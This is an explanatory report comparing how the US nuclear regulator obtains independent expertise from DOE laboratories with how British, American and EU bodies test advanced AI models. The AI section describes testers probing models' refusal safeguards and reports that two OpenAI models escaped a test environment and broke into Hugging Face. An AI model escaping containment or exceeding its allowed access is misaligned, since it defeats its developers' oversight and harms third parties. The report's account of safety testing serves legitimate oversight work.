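In the late 1990s, the NRC had an agreement with DOE to test whether the NRC should regulate DOE's nuclear facilities, most of which DOE approves itself. If the NRC regulated them, DOE would be a licensee in many fields, and the laboratories would have conflicts of interest in all of them.

Callan's staff thought a dedicated centre was the best way to avoid such conflicts as long as the NRC licensed only a few DOE projects. But they did not think it would work for everything. Much of the NRC's research on fuel and metal used hot cells, heavily shielded rooms in which technicians handle very radioactive material by remote control. The NRC shared their running costs with DOE, and building its own would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that owned a hot cell would need a licence from the NRC, so hiring that company would create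 another conflict.

Some of the expertise was also hard to move. NRC staff used a set of computer programs called SCALE to check, among other things, that spent fuel in a container could not start a chain reaction. Oak Ridge had written SCALE for the NRC in the late 1970s and still maintained it. It had 250,000 lines of code, and Callan's staff did not think anyone outside Oak Ridge understood it as well as the laboratory did. DOE and the industry used it too. If NRC staff used SCALE to review an application from DOE, they would be relying on DOE's own laboratory for an accurate check.

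The NRC then advertised for alternatives in 28 technical fields where the laboratories might have conflicts. Callan's successor, Travers, reported in a second paper, *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (1999), that 72 companies and universities replied and that the staff found suitable ones in 24 of the fields. They found none for research on fire protection, digital control systems, radiation damage or the behaviour of fuel.

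In seven of the 24 fields, every suitable company or university had a potential conflict of interest of its own, which left 17 of the original 28 fields with at least one supplier that appeared to have none. For example, all the firms that could help prevent accidental chain reactions had worked extensively at DOE's sites. Many of the firms that understood waste and decommissioning had fewer than 100 employees, so a few NRC projects might have occupied all their staff.

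Travers decided to keep using waivers, and to consider expanding the centre only if they were not enough. This was the cheap option, and Callan's staff had warned that frequent waivers could damage the credibility of the NRC's policy. But the search showed that the NRC could not avoid conflicts of interest just by no longer using DOE's laboratories, because in a small field most people who know enough to check a design have worked for someone with an interest in it.

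A separate centre was easier to build for nuclear waste. Much of the NRC's work on the repository needed experts in rock, groundwater and corrosion, who also work in universities and in the oil and mining industries. They can do a good deal without a test reactor or a hot cell. The NRC also had about twenty years to prepare, because DOE took that long to apply.

### The Yucca Mountain review

DOE submitted its application in June 2008. DOE had to show that people living near the mountain would receive only small doses of radiation over the next million years. Since no experiment can run that long, it relied on computer models of how water would seep through the rock, how the metal containers would corrode, and how earthquakes or a volcanic eruption might affect them. Sandia, one of the NRC's main suppliers of reactor research, had been DOE's lead laboratory for this science since 2006.

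The centre's staff had worked with the NRC on these questions for two decades, including in technical meetings with DOE before the application. They now reviewed the application alongside the NRC's own staff. According to *Independent, Objective, and Transparent Regulatory Decision Making*, a 2009 conference abstract, they also had to look at the information opponents submitted in the licensing hearing and went through strict checks for conflicts of interest.

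The review soon became political. In 2010 the Obama administration gave up on Yucca Mountain and DOE tried to withdraw its application. The NRC stopped its review in 2011, but a federal appeals court ordered it to resume in August 2013. The NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation in January 2015. They found that DOE had met most of the requirements but recommended against allowing construction yet, mainly because DOE did not have the rights to all the land and water it needed.

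The evaluation mostly favoured DOE, but its conclusions alone do not show whether the centre was biased or independent. The result is more credible than it would have been if Sandia had helped to write it. But the hearing never reached the stage where Nevada and other opponents, who had raised hundreds of objections, could question the NRC's experts about them under oath. The emergency cooling hearings had shown how much such questioning can reveal. There is good evidence that the centre was free of DOE's influence, but without that questioning there is much less evidence about whether its advice was right.

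The centre also depended on the NRC, its only sponsor. Its staff had no reason to please DOE, but they had reason to avoid embarrassing the NRC, which renewed their contract. Any regulator with its own laboratory would have this problem. Dependence on the regulator matters less than dependence on the applicant, because the NRC gains nothing from approving an unsafe repository. But it could make scientists slow to tell the NRC that one of its rules was wrong.

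### After the money stopped

The NRC last received money from the Nuclear Waste Fund in fiscal year 2011. Between September 2012 and March 2018 it spent $25.1 million on the centre's main contract, a third of the maximum. DOE had no say over the centre's work, but its decision to abandon the repository took away most of the centre's income.

The NRC tried to keep the expertise by giving the centre other work. NRC lawyers relied on an exception in the procurement rules that lets an agency give such a centre work without competition to maintain essential research skills. From 2014 NRC offices could order work outside the original charter, and by 2016 this made up most of the centre's work for the NRC. The centre reviewed earthquake safety at American plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident and the environmental effects of uranium sites. It also worked on fire safety, a field in which the NRC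 had found no alternative to DOE's laboratories in 1999.

Orders outside the charter brought in another $13.4 million between December 2013 and March 2018. Together the two contracts came to less than $8 million a year, whereas the NRC had been willing to spend $25 million a year before 2012.

Some of the waste work continued. The centre helped with the environmental review of a proposed store for spent fuel in New Mexico, and the Southwest Research Institute says it wrote seven reports to preserve what its staff had learned from decades of repository research. In a 2018 order, the NRC said it wanted to be ready for changes in national waste policy. The contract signed that year allowed for about $30 million from the Nuclear Waste Fund, presumably in case the licensing of Yucca Mountain resumed.

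This was not enough to support the centre. In October 2021 the Southwest Research Institute told the NRC that it had been running the centre at a loss for several years. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023), the losses were $600,000 in fiscal year 2021 and $1.5 million in 2022. The NRC spent the winter negotiating cost cuts and a reorganisation.

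The institute claimed that the NRC owed it $599,414 for 89 completed jobs, some of them more than ten years old. It had not sent the final invoices because the NRC lacked the staff to process them and had asked it to wait. The bills were overdue by an average of more than three years. The institute had also made mistakes. The 2018 evaluation had found that it left hourly rates off its invoices and charged a higher overhead rate than its contract then allowed. NRC employees approved the invoices anyway.

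The centre has also looked for other customers. Southwest Research Institute's undated brochure *Engineering and Technical Support for Risk-informed License Applications* offers the centre's services to the operators of nuclear facilities as well as to regulators. The centre also does research for foreign governments, according to the Exchange Monitor's 2018 news report *NRC Renews Contract for Nuclear Waste Analyses Center*. This work brings in money and keeps its experts busy. But the NRC now has to check whether the centre is working for a company whose application it is reviewing, one of the conflicts the NRC created the centre to avoid.

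Callan's staff had foreseen much of this in 1998, when they warned that a dedicated centre needs a long-term financial commitment and that specialists are hard to keep on the payroll if the regulator only needs them occasionally. The centre shows that a regulator can build independent expertise in a field where it has secure funding, years to prepare and little need for expensive facilities, but keeping that expertise without an application to review has been much harder.

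The three commissioners then in office voted in July 2022 to keep the centre, and the NRC renewed its contract for the seventh time in March 2023. The renewal covered one year, with four one-year options that could extend it to 29 March 2028. The centre no longer works on the Yucca Mountain application, on which the NRC had stopped work by 2023. It now works mainly on the storage and transport of spent fuel, and the NRC pays for this from its general budget.

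## Reactors that the Department of Energy approves itself

DOE has never needed the NRC's permission for most of its reactors, although it did need it to build a waste repository. The breakup of the AEC ended the double role only for commercial nuclear power. ERDA, and from 1977 DOE, continued to build reactors for research and weapons work and to decide whether they were safe. This made little difference to the power industry, because a company that wanted to sell electricity from a reactor still needed an NRC licence. Since 2025, however, private companies have been testing reactors under DOE's approval, and the NRC now lets them use that approval as evidence when they apply for a commercial licence.

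### Which of DOE's reactors need a licence

Under the Atomic Energy Act, a reactor that a contractor runs on the government's behalf generally does not need a licence. In section 202 of the Energy Reorganization Act, Congress made exceptions for four kinds of ERDA facility:

- demonstration breeder reactors cooled by liquid metal;
- other demonstration reactors, unless they already existed when the Act took effect;
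- facilities mainly for storing highly radioactive waste from licensed plants;
- facilities for the long-term storage of ERDA's own highly radioactive waste, unless they were part of research and development.

A demonstration reactor needs a licence if it supplies power as part of a utility's system, or if its operators run it in any other way for the purpose of "demonstrating the suitability for commercial application" of that type of reactor.

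Whether a reactor needs an NRC licence depends on its purpose, not its size or how dangerous it is. The breeder that ERDA planned at Clinch River in Tennessee needed one because it was supposed to show utilities that breeders could generate electricity. The Fast Flux Test Facility belonged to the same programme and used the same kind of coolant, but it did not need a licence because it was only for tests. The Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, which can produce up to 250 megawatts of heat and has been running since 1967, does not need one either.

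In three of the sections that set up the NRC's offices, Congress also specified that nothing in them limited ERDA's responsibility for the safety or security of its own activities.

### How DOE's approval differs from a licence

To get DOE's approval, the organization that will run a reactor writes a safety analysis describing possible accidents and the equipment and operating limits that should prevent or contain them. DOE staff review the analysis, and a DOE official accepts it or asks for changes. Before start-up, another team checks that the finished reactor, its procedures and its operators match what the documents describe.

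The company Oklo took its Groves Isotope Test Reactor, near Lockhart, Texas, through the later steps in 2026. World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026) reports that DOE completed its readiness review in July and allowed Oklo to load the fuel. In August the reactor reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. DOE lifted the last remaining "hold point" in November, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026).

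An NRC review covers much of the same ground, but different people make the decision. The secretary of energy, a member of the president's cabinet, oversees both the officials who promote nuclear power and those who approve DOE's reactors. The NRC has five commissioners who serve five-year terms, and no more than three can be from one party. The 1974 Act gives them some protection by listing inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for dismissal, but President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without citing any of the three.

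The public also has much less opportunity to object at DOE. People who live near a proposed commercial plant can ask for a hearing before an NRC licensing board and challenge the experts' evidence there. DOE has no licensing boards, so nobody can question its experts the way the AEC's opponents questioned Haire in 1972.

The NRC publishes its staff's safety evaluation and most of each application, leaving out commercial secrets and security information. DOE does not routinely publish the whole case for a reactor, so an outsider may learn that DOE has approved one without being able to check why.

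### A board that could only recommend

During the Cold War, the government shielded its weapons plants from outside oversight. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) says that workers, neighbours and the environment suffered serious harm, and that revelations about reckless operations led to reforms as the war ended. As one of these reforms, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988.

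The Board has five seats and its own technical staff, and it reviews the design and operation of DOE's defence facilities. When it finds a problem, it can send a formal recommendation to the secretary of energy, who must publicly accept or reject it. It cannot issue a licence, impose a fine or close a plant. Its influence depends on knowing what is happening inside the plants and on how embarrassing it would be for a secretary to ignore it. It has no authority over civilian test reactors, so it does not review projects like Groves.

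In the 1990s DOE considered giving up much more of its authority. An advisory committee it had set up recommended in 1995 that outside agencies regulate nearly all safety at DOE sites. The NRC and DOE then agreed to the trials that made the NRC worry about conflicts of interest at the laboratories. NRC staff examined three sites as if the NRC licensed them: the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, a radiochemical plant at Oak Ridge, and a storage pool for spent fuel at Savannah River in South Carolina.

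The NRC staff concluded from the trials that the NRC could regulate such sites with few changes to its rules or to the buildings. DOE concluded that the benefits did not justify the cost, and that it was unclear whether the NRC would be regulating DOE or its contractors. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, whose department stood to lose authority, ended the effort in 1999, and Congress did not override him. None of the three sites was a reactor, so the trials were a poor guide to whether the NRC should license DOE's reactors.

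The Board remained, but by 2026 it was struggling to do its job. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the Board's chair complained to Congress in a letter that summer that the Board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities, or operational databases. According to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026), an appeal on a campaign website, only one of the five seats was filled, which left the Board without the quorum it needs to make formal recommendations. The appeal blames presidents of both parties for the vacancies.

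The Arms Control Association links DOE's refusals to the department's effort to produce more nuclear weapons. The association and the campaign website are both critics of DOE, but the chair's letter is first-hand evidence. The board can only make recommendations, and it depends on DOE, which it oversees, for information that it cannot itself force the department to provide.

### The president's reading of section 202

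On 23 May 2025 Trump signed two executive orders that changed the division of authority between DOE and the NRC. Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), allowed DOE to approve new types of reactor designed by private companies.

A DOE contract alone could not exempt a demonstration reactor from NRC licensing, because section 202 applies "notwithstanding" the general exclusion for reactors that contractors run for the government. Trump instead relied on the reactors' purpose, finding that testing advanced reactors under DOE, without selling electricity, was research to establish whether the technology worked at all. On this reading, the reactors' purpose would not be to demonstrate suitability for commercial use, so section 202 would not apply. He limited the finding to "the foreseeable future" and to reactors over which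 DOE had sufficient control.

The argument is plausible for a small experimental core that never produces useful power. A short test does not provide the long operating record or the cost data normally needed to show that a reactor is suitable for commercial use.

The argument is weaker for a company already preparing to sell reactors. Oklo plans to use Groves to train staff for its future plants and to test capabilities relevant to its Aurora power reactor. When a DOE official praised the pilot programme in November 2026, he described how quickly the industry could move from design "to demonstration". The NRC also calls the reactors that DOE approves "demonstration reactors" in its new rule. This wording does not settle the legal question, but section 202 does not define the boundary between research and commercial demonstration, and a court might draw it differently from the president.

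Trump also told the secretary of energy to approve at least three reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of having all three critical by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. He set this number before any company had applied. Each applicant would get a team to help it through the process quickly. The team would include representatives of the DOE offices that could approve or oppose the application, and they would report directly to the secretary for this work.

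This combines promotion and regulation more closely than the AEC did in its last years. From 1961 the AEC's licensing staff were at least separate from the officials who developed reactors. Under the order, the people who judge an application also have to help the applicant, and their superior has instructions to approve at least three reactors. It would be hard for them to conclude that fewer than three were ready, though they may still do honest work, and a good engineer can help a company fix its design without overlooking a fault.

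### Eleven projects and a deadline

DOE chose 11 projects in August 2025. According to NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026), the department also rewrote its safety and security standards for reactors, consulting the companies but not the public, and exempted the new reactors from environmental reviews. DOE has called the rules it removed "unnecessary" and says it has not compromised safety.

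Most of the first reactors to start were very small. The company Antares reports a "zero-power" test, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but produces hardly any heat (World Nuclear News, *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme*, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) counted Aalo Atomics' reactor as the fourth to reach criticality, in time for the deadline. Groves followed, making at least five. The table lists four of them.

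| Reactor | Company | Location | First criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | Early June 2026 |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Utah | 18 June 2026 |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | By 4 July 2026 |
| Groves | Oklo | Near Lockhart, Texas | August 2026 |

Other projects were further behind. In August, DOE approved the safety design of an underground reactor by the company Deep Fission, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

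By late June, Ward 250 was producing only tens of kilowatts of heat, which affects both the risk and what anyone can learn from it. If it ran at 50 kilowatts, its decay heat just after shutdown would be about 3 kilowatts, roughly the power of an electric kettle, compared with some 200 megawatts at a large power plant. Losing coolant is therefore much less dangerous in such a small reactor, which is a good argument for a simpler review.

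For the same reason, a test at this power shows very little about whether a commercial version would stay cool in an accident. It can confirm that the core reaches criticality as the designers calculated and that the control rods work. Even LOFT, which produced a thousand times as much heat, was an imperfect guide to how a power plant would behave.

### How the NRC can use DOE's approval

Section 5(d) of Trump's other order, Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), required the NRC to create a faster way to approve reactors for commercial use if DOE or the Defense Department had tested their designs and shown that they function safely. The NRC was to review only the risks arising from the new commercial use, "rather than revisiting risks that have already been addressed" by either department.

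The same order added "facilitating nuclear power" to the NRC's mission and required the agency to weigh the economic and national security benefits of reactors alongside safety. Trump blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from remote risks "instead of efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy". Congress had already moved partly in this direction in 2024, when it required the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. But Congress had created the NRC in 1974 so that the regulator would no longer have to promote the industry.

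Trump also gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on any new reactor, and told it to enforce the limit by capping the hourly fees it charges applicants. A late review would then cost the NRC money, which gives its staff a reason to accept DOE's findings even where the rules allow them to start again.

The NRC began by observing DOE's work. In October 2025 the two agencies signed the addendum on sharing their knowledge of advanced reactors. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance says that under the broader agreement NRC employees can work on DOE's safety reviews, and DOE can invite the NRC to observe its tests as long as the NRC does not interfere. In 2026 the NRC told its staff to treat this observation like the discussions they already hold with companies before an application. Observers can learn about a design early and ask about its weak points, but DOE makes the decision.

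On 22 October 2026 the NRC finished its rule carrying out section 5(d). It had proposed the rule in April and received 136 comments, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A company with a new type of reactor must show that its safety features work, usually through a combination of analysis, tests and experience. Under the new rule, the company can cite DOE's approval as part of that proof. It must explain which NRC requirements the approval helps to satisfy, and account for any differences in design, site, hazards or the assumptions behind the safety case.

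Suppose a company has tested a small reactor in the Idaho desert and wants to sell a version with ten times the power for use near a town. It could cite DOE's finding that the control rods shut the test reactor down, but it would have to show that the rods also work in the larger core. It would also need to deal with the extra decay heat, the local earthquake risk and the people living nearby. If it sold an identical reactor for an identical site, the NRC would have much less to examine.

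The rule is more cautious than the order behind it. Applicants still have to meet all of the NRC's requirements, and the NRC did not promise to accept DOE's conclusions. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the rule was "not a shortcut" (Reuters, *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects*, 2026). He added that the NRC's reviews could be stricter than the other departments' on off-site harm from an accident and on natural hazards such as earthquakes and tornadoes.

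The NRC's guidance for applicants took effect on 23 November 2026, 18 months after Trump signed the order. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) describes it as voluntary and limited to certain basic subjects. Until then, the NRC had used DOE's reviews mainly to prepare itself. How far the NRC trusts those reviews will become clear only when its staff disagree with DOE about a reactor that a company wants to sell.

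### Speed and the promoter's judgement

Supporters of the change point first to how few reactors were built under the old system. According to Trump's order, only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had gone into commercial operation. Oklo took less than a year to go from breaking ground to criticality. Nick Touran, the chief nuclear officer of a company outside the programme, told NPR, "We haven't done anything this fast, basically ever." He thinks building small reactors and finding out whether they have a market is much better than another forty years of talk.

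Nieh argues that if DOE has already examined a shutdown system and watched it operate, asking the company to prove the same thing again takes time that reviewers could spend studying something new. This is a real concern because applications are expected to rise.

The AEC's long dispute over untested emergency cooling is another reason to test early. A company that builds a small reactor first will at least have some measurements to show the NRC. Several of the new designs also use fuel that withstands higher temperatures, which should make a meltdown less likely, though a regulator has to check that claim.

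Edwin Lyman is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which led the opposition in the 1972 hearings. He calls the race to 4 July "essentially an exercise in public relations". In his view, DOE has discarded decades of safety lessons and is taking the country back to the 1950s. He also warns against confusing a working test reactor with one that can produce electricity steadily and safely. Lyman told Reuters that the NRC's procedures, though flawed, were "far more rigorous and transparent" than those of DOE or the Defense Department, and that the NRC must not simply copy their decisions.

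When the two agencies published their agreement in November 2025, scientists and former regulators also warned that fast-tracking designs DOE had approved could endanger public health, according to *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* (Camacho, 2025).

Much of this disagreement depends on what the NRC takes from DOE. Test data are useful whoever collects them, if the NRC can see all of them and judge how the company made the measurements. The NRC relied on data from LOFT, a DOE reactor, but it had chosen the experiments itself. DOE's approval differs from test data because it includes a judgement that the remaining risks are acceptable. DOE made that judgement for a small reactor, under standards it had just rewritten, with a presidential deadline approaching. The new rule allows an applicant to cite both the data and the approval.

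Lyman's objection is therefore strongest where the NRC would accept DOE's conclusion without examining the evidence, and much weaker where the NRC uses DOE's measurements in its own review. The rule permits a thorough review, but the 18-month limit and the cap on fees make it harder to do one.

NRC staff who doubt a finding may well ask one of DOE's laboratories to check it. But under Trump's order, the relevant laboratory has a representative on the team that helps each applicant through DOE's review, so the laboratory could end up checking an approval that its own staff helped the company obtain.

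## Government AI testing bodies and the expertise they depend on

DOE's laboratories also test artificial intelligence (AI), another technology the department promotes. Since 2023 several governments have set up offices to test whether new AI models could help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon, or could escape their developers' control. The best known are the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the United States, the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, and the European Union's AI Office.

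All three testing bodies belong to parts of government that also want the AI industry to grow, so the AEC is an obvious precedent. It is a poor precedent on expertise, because Congress had laboratories and thousands of scientists to divide in 1974, while most of the people who understand advanced AI models work for the companies that build them.

A model is essentially a huge set of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training. Testers need a running copy of the model. They might give it a practice computer network to break into, let it work for several hours, and count how often it succeeds. They also try to get around the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. To learn what it could do without those safeguards, they need a version that lacks them, which only the developer can supply before release.

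| | CAISSI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | US Commerce Department | British technology department until July 2026 | European Commission |
| Resources | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year, over 100 technical staff | 36 people in the evaluation unit |
| Who runs the tests | Own staff, with other agencies and companies | Mainly own staff | Own staff or outside experts |
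| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Goodwill | Law |

### A small American centre

CAISSI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce also told the center, which measures the dangers of American models, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Its current name includes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

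CAISI has about an eighth of the funding of its British counterpart, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST then took over as acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models behaved.

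The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House in October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news website The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. But the White House also promotes AI. That same month, Trump gave his director of national intelligence the additional job of coordinating the effort to keep the United States ahead in AI.

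CAISI gets access to unreleased models under agreements that companies sign voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, signed the first ones in August 2024. The administration has more influence than these agreements suggest. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use the two developers' new models. A developer that needs the White House to approve its customers has a good reason to cooperate with government testers, although a later president could use the same influence to keep the testers out.

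Some of the test material comes from industry. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a standard set of tests meant to help agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, and one developer, Meta, bought 49 per cent of it in 2025. The NRC would have required a contractor to disclose a tie like this before advising on Meta's product.

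NIST has also started grading models on data it keeps private, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). This is useful because a model may have memorised the answers to any test its developer could find online. The data also belongs to the government, which can keep it through a reorganisation.

### A British institute that lost access for 17 days

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the largest technical staff of the three, as far as published figures show. It employs former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and has its own computing resources. It says it recruits well partly because of a "unique structure within the government" that lets it work like a start-up. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting top technical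 people despite paying less than companies.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He merged it with the business department and moved digital policy to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Ball thought the changes scattered responsibility for technology across the government (*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, 2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee on science, warned that the departments taking over the work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026).

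AISI's work seems to have changed very little. In October its website still described it as part of the abolished department. If AISI moved to the merged business department, its parent department now has an even stronger interest in economic growth. But AISI would have kept its staff, computers and software wherever it moved.

In late September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) new models until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes another explanation: "Because they're American companies".

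No British law requires companies to share models with AISI, so it could not insist. The problem may also predate the request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The White House dropped its request after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a sign that the administration was softening towards international safety work. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI then resumed testing unreleased models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The UK government also announced changes to a cybersecurity bill so that officials could review serious AI incidents. Reviewing incidents afterwards is useful but does not replace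 a right to test models beforehand.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test those models without permission. AISI found that recent open models from China had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A testing body could therefore learn a good deal about the dangers without any company's cooperation, though several months late.

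The British government both promotes and tests AI, and often announces funding for both together. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120 million for AISI and £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. It also announces a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is separate from AISI, and the companies do not receive lenient test results in return, but the government is accepting more from them than it is adding to the budget of the institute that tests their products.

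Until September, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Her work as adviser covered economic growth as well as national security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI minister thanked her for building up AISI and for establishing "AI Growth Zones across the UK". Her two roles gave AISI's findings a direct route to the prime minister, but it would have been awkward if those findings had ever been a reason to slow the growth she was helping to plan.

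### European powers and 36 evaluators

The AI Office has the legal power that AISI lacks. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the right to enforce the EU's AI Act against the companies that supply general-purpose models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for a Chinese business news site, lists what the office can now do under the Act:

- demand documents and information (Article 91);
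- evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92);
- order the company to correct a problem (Article 93);
- fine it (Article 101).

A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in Europe, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers give companies a strong reason to cooperate with the AI Office, but the office also needs staff who know what to ask them.

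The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Article 92 helps by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. In 2025 the Commission also offered about €9 million in contracts for technical help on risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The office therefore buys expertise, as the NRC did, and has the same difficulty judging work that its own staff could not have done.

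The EU's AI Office has started cautiously. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism within the EU of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. An embarrassment came in July, just before the office's powers took effect, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

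The European Commission also both promotes and regulates AI. Its *AI Act* page describes the law as addressing the risks of AI and positioning Europe to lead in it. The Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 with units for innovation and robotics as well as safety and compliance. The staff who enforce the Act and those who encourage European companies to use AI have the same employer and, to some extent, the same managers.

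### What DOE's laboratories contribute

Most of the knowledge needed to test an AI model for hacking exists outside governments, but information about nuclear weapon design is secret by law in the United States, even if a private person works it out independently. A company can ask its model how to build a nuclear bomb, but its employees generally do not know whether the answer is right, and the people who do know are not free to tell them. Many of those people work at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

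Anthropic described one way around this in August 2025. After testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about power stations or medicine. The list was not too secret for Anthropic's engineers to see, and they used it to write hundreds of artificial conversations and to build a filter, which classified about 96 per cent of those conversations correctly in early tests. Anthropic could not have built the filter alone, and it made the product safer without DOE having to give away a design.

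DOE's laboratories have also taken part in wider government testing. In November 2024 the Commerce Department formed a task force on the national security risks of AI. The AI Safety Institute chaired it, and ten of DOE's laboratories were members. As in reactor research, an office in another department coordinates the work and DOE's contractors supply much of the expertise.

DOE also promotes AI more actively than most departments. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, directing DOE to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-driven research. A month later DOE announced agreements with 24 organisations to work on it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A laboratory may therefore test a company's model for dangerous knowledge while other scientists there rely on that company's models for their research.

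This conflict of interest does less harm than the AEC's did, because DOE does not decide whether a company may release a model. If a laboratory tests a model too leniently, the company only misses a warning. But secrecy makes the conflict harder to detect. Outsiders could eventually read the semiscale results and argue about them in a public hearing, but nobody without a security clearance can check whether DOE was right that a model contained too little knowledge to help a bomb-maker.

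### Who holds what

The table compares what a regulator needed to check a reactor in 1974 with what a testing body needs to check an AI model now.

| | Reactors, 1974 | AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Government laboratories run by contractors, and reactor manufacturers | Mostly AI companies, with weapons experts at DOE |
| Test equipment | Purpose-built reactors and rigs owned by the AEC | Computing centres, mostly private, and software that is easy to copy |
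| Data | Laboratory reports and manufacturers' test results | Records of training and use at the companies, secret test questions in government, weapons data at DOE |
| Object tested | A small imitation of a power plant | The actual model, usually on the company's computers |
| Claim on outside help | Section 205, and the power to refuse a licence | Law in the EU, goodwill or agreements elsewhere |

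The largest difference is in how governments can get experts. Congress could have given the NRC a laboratory and its scientists in 1974. No government can transfer the employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind by reorganizing its departments. It can hire them individually, as AISI has done, but it has to compete with their employers' pay, and their knowledge goes out of date unless they keep working with new models.

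Equipment is a smaller obstacle for AI testing than it was for nuclear power. LOFT took more than a decade to build and could not be moved from Idaho. An AI tester can rent computers and copy test software in minutes. AISI has published its main testing program, Inspect, and several other national institutes use it, including the one in the United States. A new testing body could start with much the same tools as an established one.

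Like the NRC's own computer codes, Inspect lets a government check a company's figures. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like it to become the standard tool for governments, auditors and developers, which would make results easier to compare. But as with the code package that the NRC and Exxon Nuclear both used, a mistake in the shared code could affect every user's results at once.

AI testers also have an advantage over reactor engineers because they can test an exact copy of a model, whereas experts argued for years about how well LOFT's results applied to a full-sized plant. But developers replace their models every few months, and testers may learn little about a new model from findings about its predecessor. Test results on emergency cooling stayed useful for years, and a reactor may run for decades.

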